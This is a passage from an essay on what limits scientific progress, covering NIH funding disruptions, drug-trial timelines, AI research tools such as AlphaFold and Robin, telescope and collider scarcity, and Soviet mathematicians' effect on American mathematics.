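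An agency that suddenly wants a lot of research on a new virus can face a shortage of experts even while qualified biologists in other areas go without grants. Because specialized knowledge is the constraint in that case, the agency may need to start training people years before it needs them.

### Steady totals and interrupted grants in 2025 and 2026

Total spending held up during the recent disruption at the NIH, unlike in the slowdown after 2003. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the agency spent its full budget for outside research in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, including $35.2 billion in 2026. But the number of grants it funded fell from roughly 64,000 in 2024 to just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026. *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026) also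 reports that experts think the steady total hides deeper disruption.

New and competing NIH awards, which scientists must win against other applicants, fell by 19% in 2025, or about 3,000 grants. They recovered to 15,680 in 2026, 2% below the 2024 level, but the money came very late. A government shutdown stopped most awards in October and November 2025, and by the end of March 2026 the NIH had made 54% fewer competitive awards than at the same point two years earlier.

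One reason for the fall in 2025 was a change in how the NIH pays for grants. Berg (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, suggests that the size of the NIH's appropriation and a proposal's chance of success are perhaps the two most important numbers for researchers. Multiyear funding, which pays for a whole project at the start, can reduce the chance of success even when the appropriation does not change. A five-year grant of $400,000 a year normally takes $400,000 from each year's budget. Paid in advance, it takes $2 million from the first year's budget, enough for the first year of five such grants, and nothing from the next four. The shortage of money for new grants is therefore worst in the year the agency switches. AAMC estimates that the share of competitive research project grants paid this way rose from 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, and was 22% in 2026.

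These figures count awards, so they do not measure success rates, which also depend on the number of applications. If scientists reacted as they did after 2003, by applying more often, the chance of success in 2026 was still well below its 2024 level, even though the number of competitive awards had almost recovered.

The NIH also terminated many grants partway through. The loss is greater than the unspent money when a project depends on living materials or on following the same patients for years. Restarting a grant six months later may not bring back a lost mouse colony, and scientists can take decades to recover from losing specialized materials, as they did after the laboratory fires and floods described in the previous section.

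The AAMC says the disruptions led institutions to reduce staff and admit fewer graduate students. Its members depend on this money, so they have an interest in stressing the harm, but such cuts would be a reasonable response for a university that doesn't know until August which grants it will have. Fewer students now will mean fewer new scientists in the early 2030s, so unreliable funding could eventually create the shortage of trained people that biomedicine has so far avoided.

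Some of the remaining money went to newcomers. NIH (2026) reports that 1,648 early-stage investigators received R01-type grants in 2026, the most on record and 25% above the ten-year average. Researchers who received their first R01-type grant in 2025 were 42 on average, about the same as twenty years earlier.

### What the field lacks

American biomedicine generally has enough trained people but too few independent posts, because universities lack money they can rely on for decades. Laboratories found postdocs when funding grew, but once it stopped growing, thousands of scientists who wanted to run their own projects could not get grants. A new professor may stay for thirty years, while a grant lasts only a few, so a temporary surge in funding pays mostly for temporary jobs. Another rapid doubling of funding would probably produce another surplus of postdocs. Freeman and Van Reenen propose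 smoother growth, with part of each grant going into a reserve that supports researchers when budgets level off.

Additional posts would be more productive at some institutions than at others. In *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu (2025) followed over 19,000 life scientists who changed institutions. They estimate that 50–60% of the difference in output between institutions comes from the institutions themselves, and that star researchers account for two-thirds of this effect. A scientist who moves to a place where average output is 20% higher can expect to produce 10–12% more. Funding can pay for another laboratory much more easily than it can supply such colleagues, so biomedicine may well be limited by the number of these researchers rather than by money.

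In most of the field, cheap machine labor would have much the same effect as a larger grant, at least for analyzing data and writing proposals. It would help less with the hands-on work that occupies most postdocs, and it could weaken the case for employing them before anyone has created the independent positions they are waiting for.

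## Laboratory biology and drug development, where experiments and trials take the time

Biomedical researchers spend much of their time waiting for cells to grow, animals to age and patients to respond to treatment. Drug development involves more waiting than most biology, and the time each step takes is easier to see because regulators require companies to test drugs in stages.

### From a target to an approved drug

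Researchers developing a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, first choose a target, usually a protein they think contributes to the scarring. They then look for a molecule that acts on it. Choosing the target and designing molecules take expert thinking, but researchers also have to make each promising molecule and test it on cells and animals. Reaching a preclinical candidate, a molecule good enough for formal safety tests, usually takes at least five or six years, according to *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025). One company that used AI to find a drug for pulmonary fibrosis reported reaching that stage in 18 months.

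After safety tests in animals, the drug goes through three phases of human trials. The trial figures in the table come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Duration | Share moving on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to preclinical candidate | 5–6 years or more | – | Expert thinking and bench work |
| Phase 1: 20–100 people | Several months | About 70% | Waiting for side effects |
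| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Recruiting patients and waiting for the disease to respond |
| Phase 3: 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | The same, with more patients |

Experts design each trial and analyze its results, but in between, the staff mostly recruit patients, give them the drug and take measurements. Pulmonary fibrosis progresses slowly, so a trial may have to follow each patient for a year to see whether the drug helps. More money can fill the trial sooner by paying more hospitals to recruit patients, but it can't shorten the year of follow-up. Expert thinking is the main activity again only at the end, when FDA reviewers decide whether to approve the drug.

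FDA figures show that if 100 drugs enter Phase 1, 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3 and six or seven succeed there. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) gives a higher approval rate of around 12%, which has changed little in decades, and puts the industry's spending on human trials at $140 billion a year. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for each new drug and a finding that the inflation-adjusted cost doubles about every nine years. It attributes part of the rise to patient recruitment, administrative staff and monitoring. Trials therefore use a lot of labor, but much of it is not research.

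When trials take this long, speeding up discovery has a limited effect on total development time. If a drug spends five and a half years in discovery and six in trials, cutting discovery to 18 months reduces the total from 11.5 years to 7.5. The whole process is then only about 1.5 times faster, even though discovery is almost four times faster.

### How far AI could speed up a research project

Most biomedical projects never reach a clinical trial, so they have more to gain from AI and automation. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 estimates of how much AI or automation had sped up particular research tasks. The estimates fell into a low group and a high group, so the researchers built two scenarios. The first assumes that current AI doubles the speed of both thinking and physical tasks. The second assumes that far more capable AI and robots would make thinking tasks 100 times faster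 and physical tasks 25 times faster.

The high estimates come from unusually favorable tasks. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. A mobile robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, and a person would have needed about half a day for each experiment.

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply their numbers to a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of experiments. Three of the 12 months are spent waiting on biological processes that nobody can speed up. Doubling the speed of everything else cuts the project to 19.5 months. Making only the thinking 100 times faster cuts it to 12.2 months. If the physical work also goes 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, including the three months of waiting.

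They then consulted eight senior biomedical researchers, who had led or coordinated studies in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Each described one of their projects, which had taken six years on average. Hebenstreit and colleagues classify 73% of that time as thinking tasks, but this includes about 14 months spent getting the paper published and two months getting ethics approval, much of it waiting for other people. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. The other thinking tasks took up about half of the average project. Reading the literature and forming hypotheses took 9%.

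The researchers also rated 12 possible limits on acceleration, on a five-point scale from insignificant to crucial. At least half of them rated these six as major or crucial:

| Possible limit | Major or crucial | Crucial |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' ability to assimilate new tools | 6 of 8 | 2 |
| Need for human ethical judgment | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Biological and physical time | 4 of 8 | 3 |
| Input data | 4 of 8 | 3 |
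| Human accountability | 4 of 8 | 3 |
| Adaptation by institutions | 4 of 8 | 2 |

Hebenstreit and colleagues describe the concern about assimilation as unanimous, but two of the eight respondents rated it only moderate. Ratings of biological time ranged from insignificant to crucial, probably because the projects differed. One respondent had to take blood from 200 people, and another was measuring an effect three months after treatment. With so few respondents, one or two different answers would reorder the table.

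Nearly all of them thought the highest speedups were too optimistic for forming hypotheses, designing experiments and carrying them out. One recalled a project that spent 12 months on experiments to optimize the wrong thing, and warned that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money even faster. The project lacked research judgment, but its timeline would show only a long experiment. Some of the time that biology appears to lose to experiments may therefore be due to a shortage of good experts.

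### What AlphaFold changed

AI has almost completely removed one slow step in biology, finding a protein's shape by experiment. Researchers had to purify the protein and then study it with X-rays or an electron microscope, which could take months or years and sometimes failed. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence, usually within hours, and Google DeepMind has released predictions for over 200 million proteins. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis describing this as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure matches five years of a student's time for each of 200 million proteins, but it greatly overstates the benefit because nobody would have spent five years on most of them.

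In structural biology, AlphaFold seems to have increased demand for some kinds of experts, judging by the hiring Cavalli found at specialist laboratories. An effect on approved drugs is harder to find, and Primack and Rychlewski (2026) argue that AI is not yet driving drug development. AIAIAI.FYI reports that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

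However, the lack of approvals is weak evidence of how useful AlphaFold has been to chemists, because it is too early to expect many. DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and first large set of predictions in 2021. A project that started then and took 11.5 years would produce a drug in about 2032, and even one that finished discovery in 18 months would be in trials now.

A protein's structure can help a chemist find a molecule that binds to it, but it doesn't show whether the molecule will help a patient. Companies first get good evidence of that in Phase 2, where two-thirds of drugs fail. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. He also reports that Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor, expects an abundance of new drug candidates to make the industry's productivity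 problems worse. Even so, according to Beasley, spending on AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025 and went mainly to areas such as molecule design, where the technology already works best.

### Co-Scientist and Robin

Newer AI systems do more of the expert's job, including choosing what to test. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two of them, Co-Scientist from Google and Robin from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse.

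Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them by comparing them in pairs (Google DeepMind, *Co-Scientist*, 2026). In one test, the developers asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Experts picked the most promising suggestions, and three of the five drugs tested were active against the cancer in laboratory experiments (AACR, *Eye on AI*, 2026). Experts guided the work, and the experiments used cell lines, so they do not show that the drugs help patients (*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

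Robin also analyzes results and proposes the next experiment. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 existing drugs. The team tested the top five, one of which worked, and gave Robin the data. In a second round they tested ten more, and the best was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma.

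The team estimated that Robin had cut the preparation for an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two, AACR reports. But people still did every physical experiment. They also used fluorescent beads, which were easier to get, instead of the material Robin had proposed feeding the cells. Robin could not write protocols precise enough to follow at the bench, and its data analysis relied heavily on instructions from experts. Robin calculated that ripasudil increased debris clearance 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results show an improvement, but the difference is large enough to affect a decision about whether to continue.

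The laboratory test was also quick, since the cells spent one hour with the drug and three more with the beads. Macular degeneration damages sight over years, so a trial of whether ripasudil preserves vision would take far longer. A May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reported further validation in human retinal cells and a second drug candidate, KL001, that nobody has yet given to people. FutureHouse has acknowledged that ripasudil needs more validation before it can count as a viable treatment, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*.

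Ghareeb and colleagues argue that drug development is limited by how fast experts can absorb the literature. By 2010, researchers understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on cells, but they took another ten years to discover that it could protect hearing. With ketamine, the gap between the insight and the new use was 22 years. These cases suggest that some useful ideas go unnoticed because experts lack time. Money may also explain part of the delay, because a company has little reason to pay for trials of an old drug that competitors can also sell.

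It is also unclear how much Robin's ranking contributed. The team tested only the top five drugs in the first round, so nobody knows whether five lower-ranked ones would have done as well. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggested including two or three lower-ranked drugs in each screen, which would be a cheap way to find out.

### Automated laboratories

If AI can produce hypotheses faster than people can test them, the obvious response is to automate the testing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that AI systems with laboratory tools can complete parts of the cycle of designing, making, testing and analyzing in a limited setup, but cannot yet work unattended as general scientists. Experts still have to check their results. In January 2026, the researchers behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, had to correct their published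 claims about how many of its materials were new and how well the syntheses had worked.

Robots save time mainly by working around the clock and handling many samples at once, which does little to speed up a single slow experiment. Automation and AI cut one protein engineering project to six months, from the usual 6 to 12. Shipping delays accounted for part of that time, and the developers think continuous operation could reduce the total to one or two weeks. Even then, experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that researchers who use remote automated laboratories also find it hard to fix problems from a distance or change direction, and exploratory work often requires both.

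Capable, a company in San Francisco, says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman attributes this speed to the company's own mouse facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. In effect, Capable avoids delays by paying skilled people to be available. An ordinary university laboratory could do the same if it had the money, but a study of a drug's effects on mice over six months would still take six months.

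### A century of progress in ten years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speedup. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) shows that this speedup would follow if about 90% of scientific labor were routine and the other 10% were a chain of insights, each depending on the last. Amdahl's law would then limit the speedup to tenfold, even if AI did the routine work instantly.

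The 90% is Liang's assumption, and it produces a tenfold speedup only if routine work takes no time. If routine work went ten times faster, which Liang considers plausible, research overall would go 5.3 times faster and a century of progress would take 19 years. Liang's model also leaves out the time experiments and trials take.

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that a small number of major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, have driven much of biology's progress, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His argument does not depend on most research being routine, because he expects AI to speed up the insights themselves, which Liang treats as something more AI agents cannot do. Amodei gives the time that experiments take as one reason not to expect a hundredfold speedup.

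A single project can go ten times faster only if at least 90% of its duration can be compressed, whether or not the work is routine. In Hebenstreit and colleagues' imaginary project, 92% can be compressed, and the project goes ten times faster only at the highest speeds assumed for both thinking and bench work. Even with instant discovery, the fibrosis drug would still take six years instead of 11.5, far short of a tenfold speedup.

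Trials can run side by side, however, so a long wait for each drug doesn't limit how many drugs arrive each year. After an initial delay, ten times as many trials could produce ten times as many drugs. That many trials would need ten times as many volunteers and, at present costs, about $1.4 trillion a year.

### Predicting which trials will fail

Better predictions could reduce the number of trials needed. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, a company that simulates clinical trials, told Beasley that the industry should ask how to run "fewer trials that are going to fail". Suppose 100 drugs are ready for Phase 2 and 33 of them would succeed. If software could identify half of the 67 failures without rejecting any good drugs, companies could get the same 33 successes from about 67 trials, or about 50 successes from 100 trials of drugs screened this way. Each drug would take as long as before,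 but analysis by experts or software would have replaced a third of the trials needed for the same number of successes.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that prediction can replace experiments, since researchers now often use predicted protein structures instead of determining them by experiment. But it was trained on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already determined, and data on how drugs affect whole patients are much harder to collect.

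There is still little evidence that the results of drug trials can be predicted. In July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a Danish company, gave Reuters its forecasts for several high-profile trials before the results came out, and five out of six were correct. The company had expected little benefit from del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. The drug then failed in a late-stage trial, which reduced Novartis's market value by $30 billion. But if 30% of such trials succeed, as the FDA's Phase 3 figure suggests, someone who predicted failure every time would have a 42% chance of getting at least five out of six right.

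Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend using simulations to filter hypotheses but not to replace experiments. They argue that simulations are often crude approximations and that records of past patients show correlations, not causes. Hebenstreit and colleagues did not count time saved by replacing experiments in their estimated speedups, so those estimates could be too low if prediction improves.

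Better predictions may also slow some trials. Tomašev and colleagues point out that as AI helps researchers tailor treatments to narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from.

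## Astronomy and particle physics, where instruments set the pace

Astronomers can't buy more time on the James Webb Space Telescope the way a drug company can speed up a trial by paying more hospitals to recruit patients. There is only one such telescope, and it already observes almost around the clock, so astronomers compete for its hours in yearly rounds run by the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI).

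### Demand for telescope time

For the observing year that began in July 2026, astronomers requested 99,782 hours on Webb and STScI approved 8,009, report Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026), in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*. That is about 12.5 hours requested for each hour granted. The ratio for Webb's first round was 4.1, according to STScI's *JWST Cycle 1 General Observer Submission Statistics* (2020). Astronomers call this ratio the oversubscription factor, and De Becker (2026), in *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*, lists it for other observatories:

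| Telescope | Hours requested per hour available |
|---|---|
| Webb, 2026–27 | 12.5 |
| Hubble | 6–12 |
| Chandra (X-ray, in space) | 4–6 |
| Keck (Hawaii) | About 5 |
| Subaru (Hawaii) | 3–5 |
| Very Large Telescope (Chile) | 2–5 |

The value of another hour of telescope time depends on the best proposals that missed out. A long queue doesn't prove that this value is high, since the time is free, and observatories have reason to welcome high oversubscription factors, which help them justify funding requests. De Becker estimates that 80–90% of proposals in a typical round are good or very good, so STScI could probably fill another 800 hours, 10% more, with projects nearly as good as those it accepted, whereas 10% more astronomers would mainly make the queue longer.

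AI spam is unlikely to be the main reason demand for Webb time grew, although AI has made proposals quicker to write and could inflate demand. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warn applicants not to treat the competition as a lottery, and mention that the people who submitted the most proposals had none accepted. STScI's *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024) put requests in the previous round at about 78,000 hours, so demand rose by 28% in a year. STScI's *Researchers Submit Record Number of Ambitious Proposals for Webb's Fifth Year* reports that the number of scientists leading proposals grew by almost 17% over the same year. More than half of the increase therefore came from more people applying, but AI may have helped some of them.

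Successful applicants also wait a long time. Most had to submit their proposals by October 15, 2025, heard the result in March 2026 and will get their data between July 2026 and June 2027, or later. Rejected applicants could apply again in September. Software that wrote a proposal in an hour and analyzed the data in a day would hardly shorten the wait between those two steps.

### The collider's timetable

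Particle physicists now face a longer wait. On June 29, 2026, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched off the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for a major upgrade, according to Nikhef's *CERN bids farewell to the LHC and enters Long Shutdown 3* (2026). The LHC had circulated its first beams in September 2008. CERN's *Longer term LHC schedule* (2024) allows 47 months for the shutdown, with the first new beam in June 2030 and operation planned until 2041. Lamont's *Updated schedule for CERN's accelerators* puts the restart about a year later than CERN had previously intended.

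Even while the collider is running, physicists can't easily change their equipment. One tracking detector in the ALICE experiment sits about 45 centimeters from the point where particles collide. CERN installed it in 2020, and nobody could reach it again until the shutdown, when engineers removed it for maintenance in November 2026, according to CERN's *The road to HiLumi* (2026). Someone who thought of a repair or a better part in 2021 would have had to wait five years to install it.

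The upgraded machine should deliver ten times as many proton collisions over its lifetime as the old one did, according to Nikhef's *Final run for the current LHC accelerator (but more to come)*. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so ten times the data cuts it to about a third.

Better analysis can replace some of these collisions. A method that cut random error by 20% would help as much as collecting 56% more data, since 1/0.8² is about 1.56. Physicists will have no new collisions between now and 2030, so extra labor, human or machine, could help them most by improving the analysis of existing data. But to match ten times the data, a new method would have to remove two-thirds of the random error, and no method can recover a rare particle decay that never happened in the detector.

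### Building costs and salaries

The two Keck telescopes cost $405 million to build, in 2019 dollars, and the Subaru telescope cost $350 million. De Becker puts the yearly cost of running an observatory, including staff, maintenance and administration, at several percent of its construction cost. At 5%, Keck would cost about $20 million a year to run. Even if all of that went to salaries, it would take about 20 years for spending on staff to match the cost of building the telescopes.

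An observatory's accounts make labor look less important than it is. Most of the astronomers who use a telescope work for universities, so their pay doesn't appear in those accounts. The construction cost also includes years of work by engineers and physicists. Much of what a budget records as an instrument is therefore past expert labor, as is the case with the specialized laboratory equipment that Baruffaldi and Gaessler studied.

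A field that wants a new instrument must also agree on which one to build. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues that astronomers and particle physicists already have more hypotheses than they can test, and describes how each community meets to agree on its next telescopes or accelerators. It recommends that funders give more weight to instruments as AI makes hypotheses easier to generate, partly because an instrument can test many hypotheses and so doesn't depend on any one of them being right. An instrument is still a large commitment to one kind of measurement, and a poor choice may constrain the field for decades, so research judgment is especially valuable in fields limited by instruments.

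### Where expert time runs short

Because telescope time is scarce, experts spend a lot of time writing and reviewing proposals for it. Astronomers submitted 2,930 proposals in Webb's latest completed round. If each took one person a week, which is only a guess, together they took more than 60 years of work, nine-tenths of it on proposals that failed. STScI then needed about 550 scientists to review them. For the next round, it has moved many of the smaller proposals to panels that grade without meeting, and STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* says that lead applicants may have to review other people's proposals the following year. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, receives about 1,700 proposals a round and already has other applicants review almost all of them, according to *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026).

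There is also too little paid researcher time to analyze existing data. Observatories usually make their data public within a year. In the latest Webb round, 231 proposals were for archival or theoretical research that needed no telescope time, only money to pay for the work. STScI accepted 24 of them, or 10%, hardly more than the 9% of observing proposals it accepted. So even with one of the most oversubscribed instruments in science, some researchers know what they want to do with the data but lack the funds to do it. Cheap machine labor could do much of this work without any more telescope time.

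A shortage of instrument builders is harder to document. In May 2026, more than 150 physicists, engineers and technicians met to check that CERN was ready for the shutdown, according to CERN's *The start of the LS3 in the LHC* (2026). The people who know a detector best are usually those who built it, and major upgrades are so far apart that a physicist may work on only two or three in a career. If builders leave between upgrades, a laboratory can't quickly hire others with the same experience. I therefore expect instrument builders to be scarcer than physicists in general, but showing this would require data on vacancies and pay.

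Software can also help observatories waste less time. *The Telescope That Points Itself* (Thompson, 2026) reports that software controlled where the 4-meter Blanco telescope in Chile pointed during two observing campaigns in 2026. Its developers had trained it on years of astronomers' decisions. A badly chosen target can ruin an observation, and the next chance may be six months away. Better scheduling can recover only the time that was being wasted. If a tenth of a telescope's hours produce nothing useful, perfect scheduling would add 11% to its output.

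### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

Other sciences may come to resemble astronomy. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, October 2026) is a thought experiment about what would limit science if AI outperformed people, at lower cost, in almost all the scientific work that needs only a computer. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, predicts a "scarcity inversion", in which ideas, software and analysis would become plentiful and four other things would hold science back.

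One limit is selection, or deciding which questions and proposals deserve more work. Another is physical access to experiments and observations. A third is validation, because somebody has to establish what the evidence supports. The last is institutional choice, in which an accountable person or body must decide whether to act on a result, keep funding the work or accept a risk. DeBardeleben thinks the change is coming first in mathematics and software, where the whole process can run inside a computer.

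The paper's main example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. The program chooses six to make in the laboratory, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Before researchers can call a material a success, they have to connect the measurements to the instrument's calibration records, each sample's processing history, and the assumptions in the models. The project leader may still have to choose between the candidate that would teach them the most and the one that an urgent mission needs.

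If the agents proposed 100,000 compositions instead, there would still be instrument time for only two. The extra candidates would help only by allowing a better choice of those two, and probably not a much better one. Suppose that the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.5 with the simulation's scores. The top scorer among 10,000 candidates would then be, on average, 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, and the top scorer among 100,000 would be 2.2 standard deviations better. A more accurate simulation would help more. If the correlation were 0.7, the top scorer among the original 10,000 would be 2.7 standard deviations better.

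Agents would therefore do more good by improving the simulation than by adding candidates. But DeBardeleben points out that a simulation's predictions depend on real-world data, and collecting more may require the same crowded instruments.

DeBardeleben expects expert work to move from routine coding and analysis toward designing experiments, building and calibrating instruments, and investigating odd results. Young scientists now learn to recognize odd results partly by doing the routine work, so laboratories would have to teach this skill another way. DeBardeleben also concludes that national laboratories would become more valuable if this happens, because they own rare facilities and protected data. DeBardeleben works at a national laboratory, but the argument applies equally to any university with a good telescope.

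### Whether agents could also choose and check

DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to the paper's own thesis. Choosing projects and checking results both involve reasoning, so agents that greatly reduce the effort of reasoning should make selection and validation easier too. DeBardeleben replies that the remaining limit comes from things reasoning cannot supply: measurements that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy, which have to come from an institution.

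I think this is convincing about physical access and much less so about selection. Researchers are already trying agents as reviewers of telescope proposals. One such system, *AstroReview* (2025), was 87% accurate at recognizing proposals that had really been accepted. That is less impressive when few proposals succeed. If the system were equally good at recognizing failures, and 88 of every 1,000 proposals succeeded, as on Webb, it would pick about 195, of which the human committee had chosen only 77. Using it as a first filter would still spare reviewers four-fifths of their reading, but would lose 11 proposals that the committee would have accepted. Since most of the rejected proposals are good, some of its disagreements with the committee may not be mistakes.

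Validation is limited partly by expert labor and partly by physical access. Agents can check calculations and trace a claim back to its data, but if what remains is a missing measurement, the limit is again physical access. For now, AI seems to be adding to the work of checking. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the blogger telescoper (2026), who edits an astrophysics journal, complains of a huge influx of papers written with AI, many of them plausible but scientifically flawed.

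Institutions can choose projects quickly. STScI's director received the committee's recommendations for Webb on March 5, 2026, and the institute announced the results eight days later, for a program that will take at least a year to carry out. But the need for applicants to accept decisions as legitimate can limit how much of this work an institution gives to AI. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI rejected half of the applications to a British call for cybersecurity research before any person had seen them. After a backlash, CRANE, the body responsible, agreed to look at all the applications again, according to the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). Applicants had not accepted the AI's right to make these decisions, whether or not the decisions were good, and CRANE probably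 lost most of the time it had hoped to save.

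## Mathematics and theoretical computer science, where expert time was almost the only input

A pure mathematician needs a library, good colleagues and a computer that costs less than a month's salary. Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or for time on an instrument, and another expert can check a proof by reading it. This is also largely true of theoretical computer science, which uses proofs to establish what computers can and can't do efficiently. The Soviet Union had little money for research that needed equipment and was weak in computer science, but it published about a third as many mathematics papers as the United States, according to Borjas and Doran in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*.

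These fields should therefore gain the most from extra labor. If labor has a weight of 0.95 in the production function from the first section and σ is 0.5, ten times the labor gives almost seven times the output. Yet when first-rate mathematicians suddenly arrived in America in the 1990s, the country's total mathematical output hardly grew.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

Soviet mathematicians had worked apart from the West for decades. In 1936 the authorities attacked Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow mathematician, partly for publishing his main results in foreign journals, and from then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet ones. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialize in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one.

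After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. Those 336 published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the 29,392 American mathematicians in the study.

Borjas and Doran estimated how much new competition each American mathematician faced by correlating the fields that person had worked in before 1990 with the fields Soviet mathematicians favored. They then compared how output changed after 1992 for Americans whose work overlapped more with Soviet work and for those whose work overlapped less. Hardly anyone had foreseen the Soviet collapse, so Americans could not have chosen their fields with it in mind.

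American mathematicians whose mix of fields perfectly matched the Soviet mix lost 0.13 papers a year relative to those with no correlation. Over 17 years, that adds up to 2.2 papers, or a third of the average American's output. Almost nobody matched perfectly. The highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, and someone with a correlation of 0.5 would have lost about a sixth of the average output. The quarter most exposed to Soviet competition also produced about a fifth fewer papers that reached the top 10% by citations. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, but they didn't produce more highly cited papers than before.

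Young mathematicians suffered most. A perfect match roughly tripled the yearly risk that those with less than ten years of experience would stop publishing, but it had no clear effect on older mathematicians.

Borjas and Doran attribute these losses to limited faculty posts and limited attention. In 1991, 12% of new American doctorates in mathematics were unemployed, while citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired faculty. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and Harvard's president asked 54 foundations for money to help the newcomers settle in American mathematics, and all of them refused. Attention is limited because a field's leading researchers can read only so much, so when more good papers appear, some that would once have been read are ignored.

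The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran find no evidence that the total grew much. But multiplying the averages puts the émigrés' papers at less than 5% of American output, so the total could not have risen much even if no American had lost a post. Counting papers also misses some of the benefit. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor turned out to know the methods he needed. As in Waldinger's study of Germany, the comparison may also count some losses twice, if departments that hired émigrés gave their next posts to Americans in other fields.

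In the 1990s, American mathematics had more capable people than paid positions. Its main input was expert time, but the field lacked the money to employ all the experts available. Machine labor avoids this limit because software doesn't need a paid position, although its output does compete for readers.

### The results of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, which it grouped into 372 families of results. DeBardeleben reports that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and said it had solved special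 cases of another 27%.

The computing was cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000. If that excludes failed attempts, and each failure cost as much as a success, the full cost per result was between $1,100 and $11,000. Even the higher figure would pay a $100,000-a-year postdoc for only about six weeks. Costs vary widely between problems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that OpenAI said the tokens needed to solve ten problems it announced in August would cost roughly $2,000 in total. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

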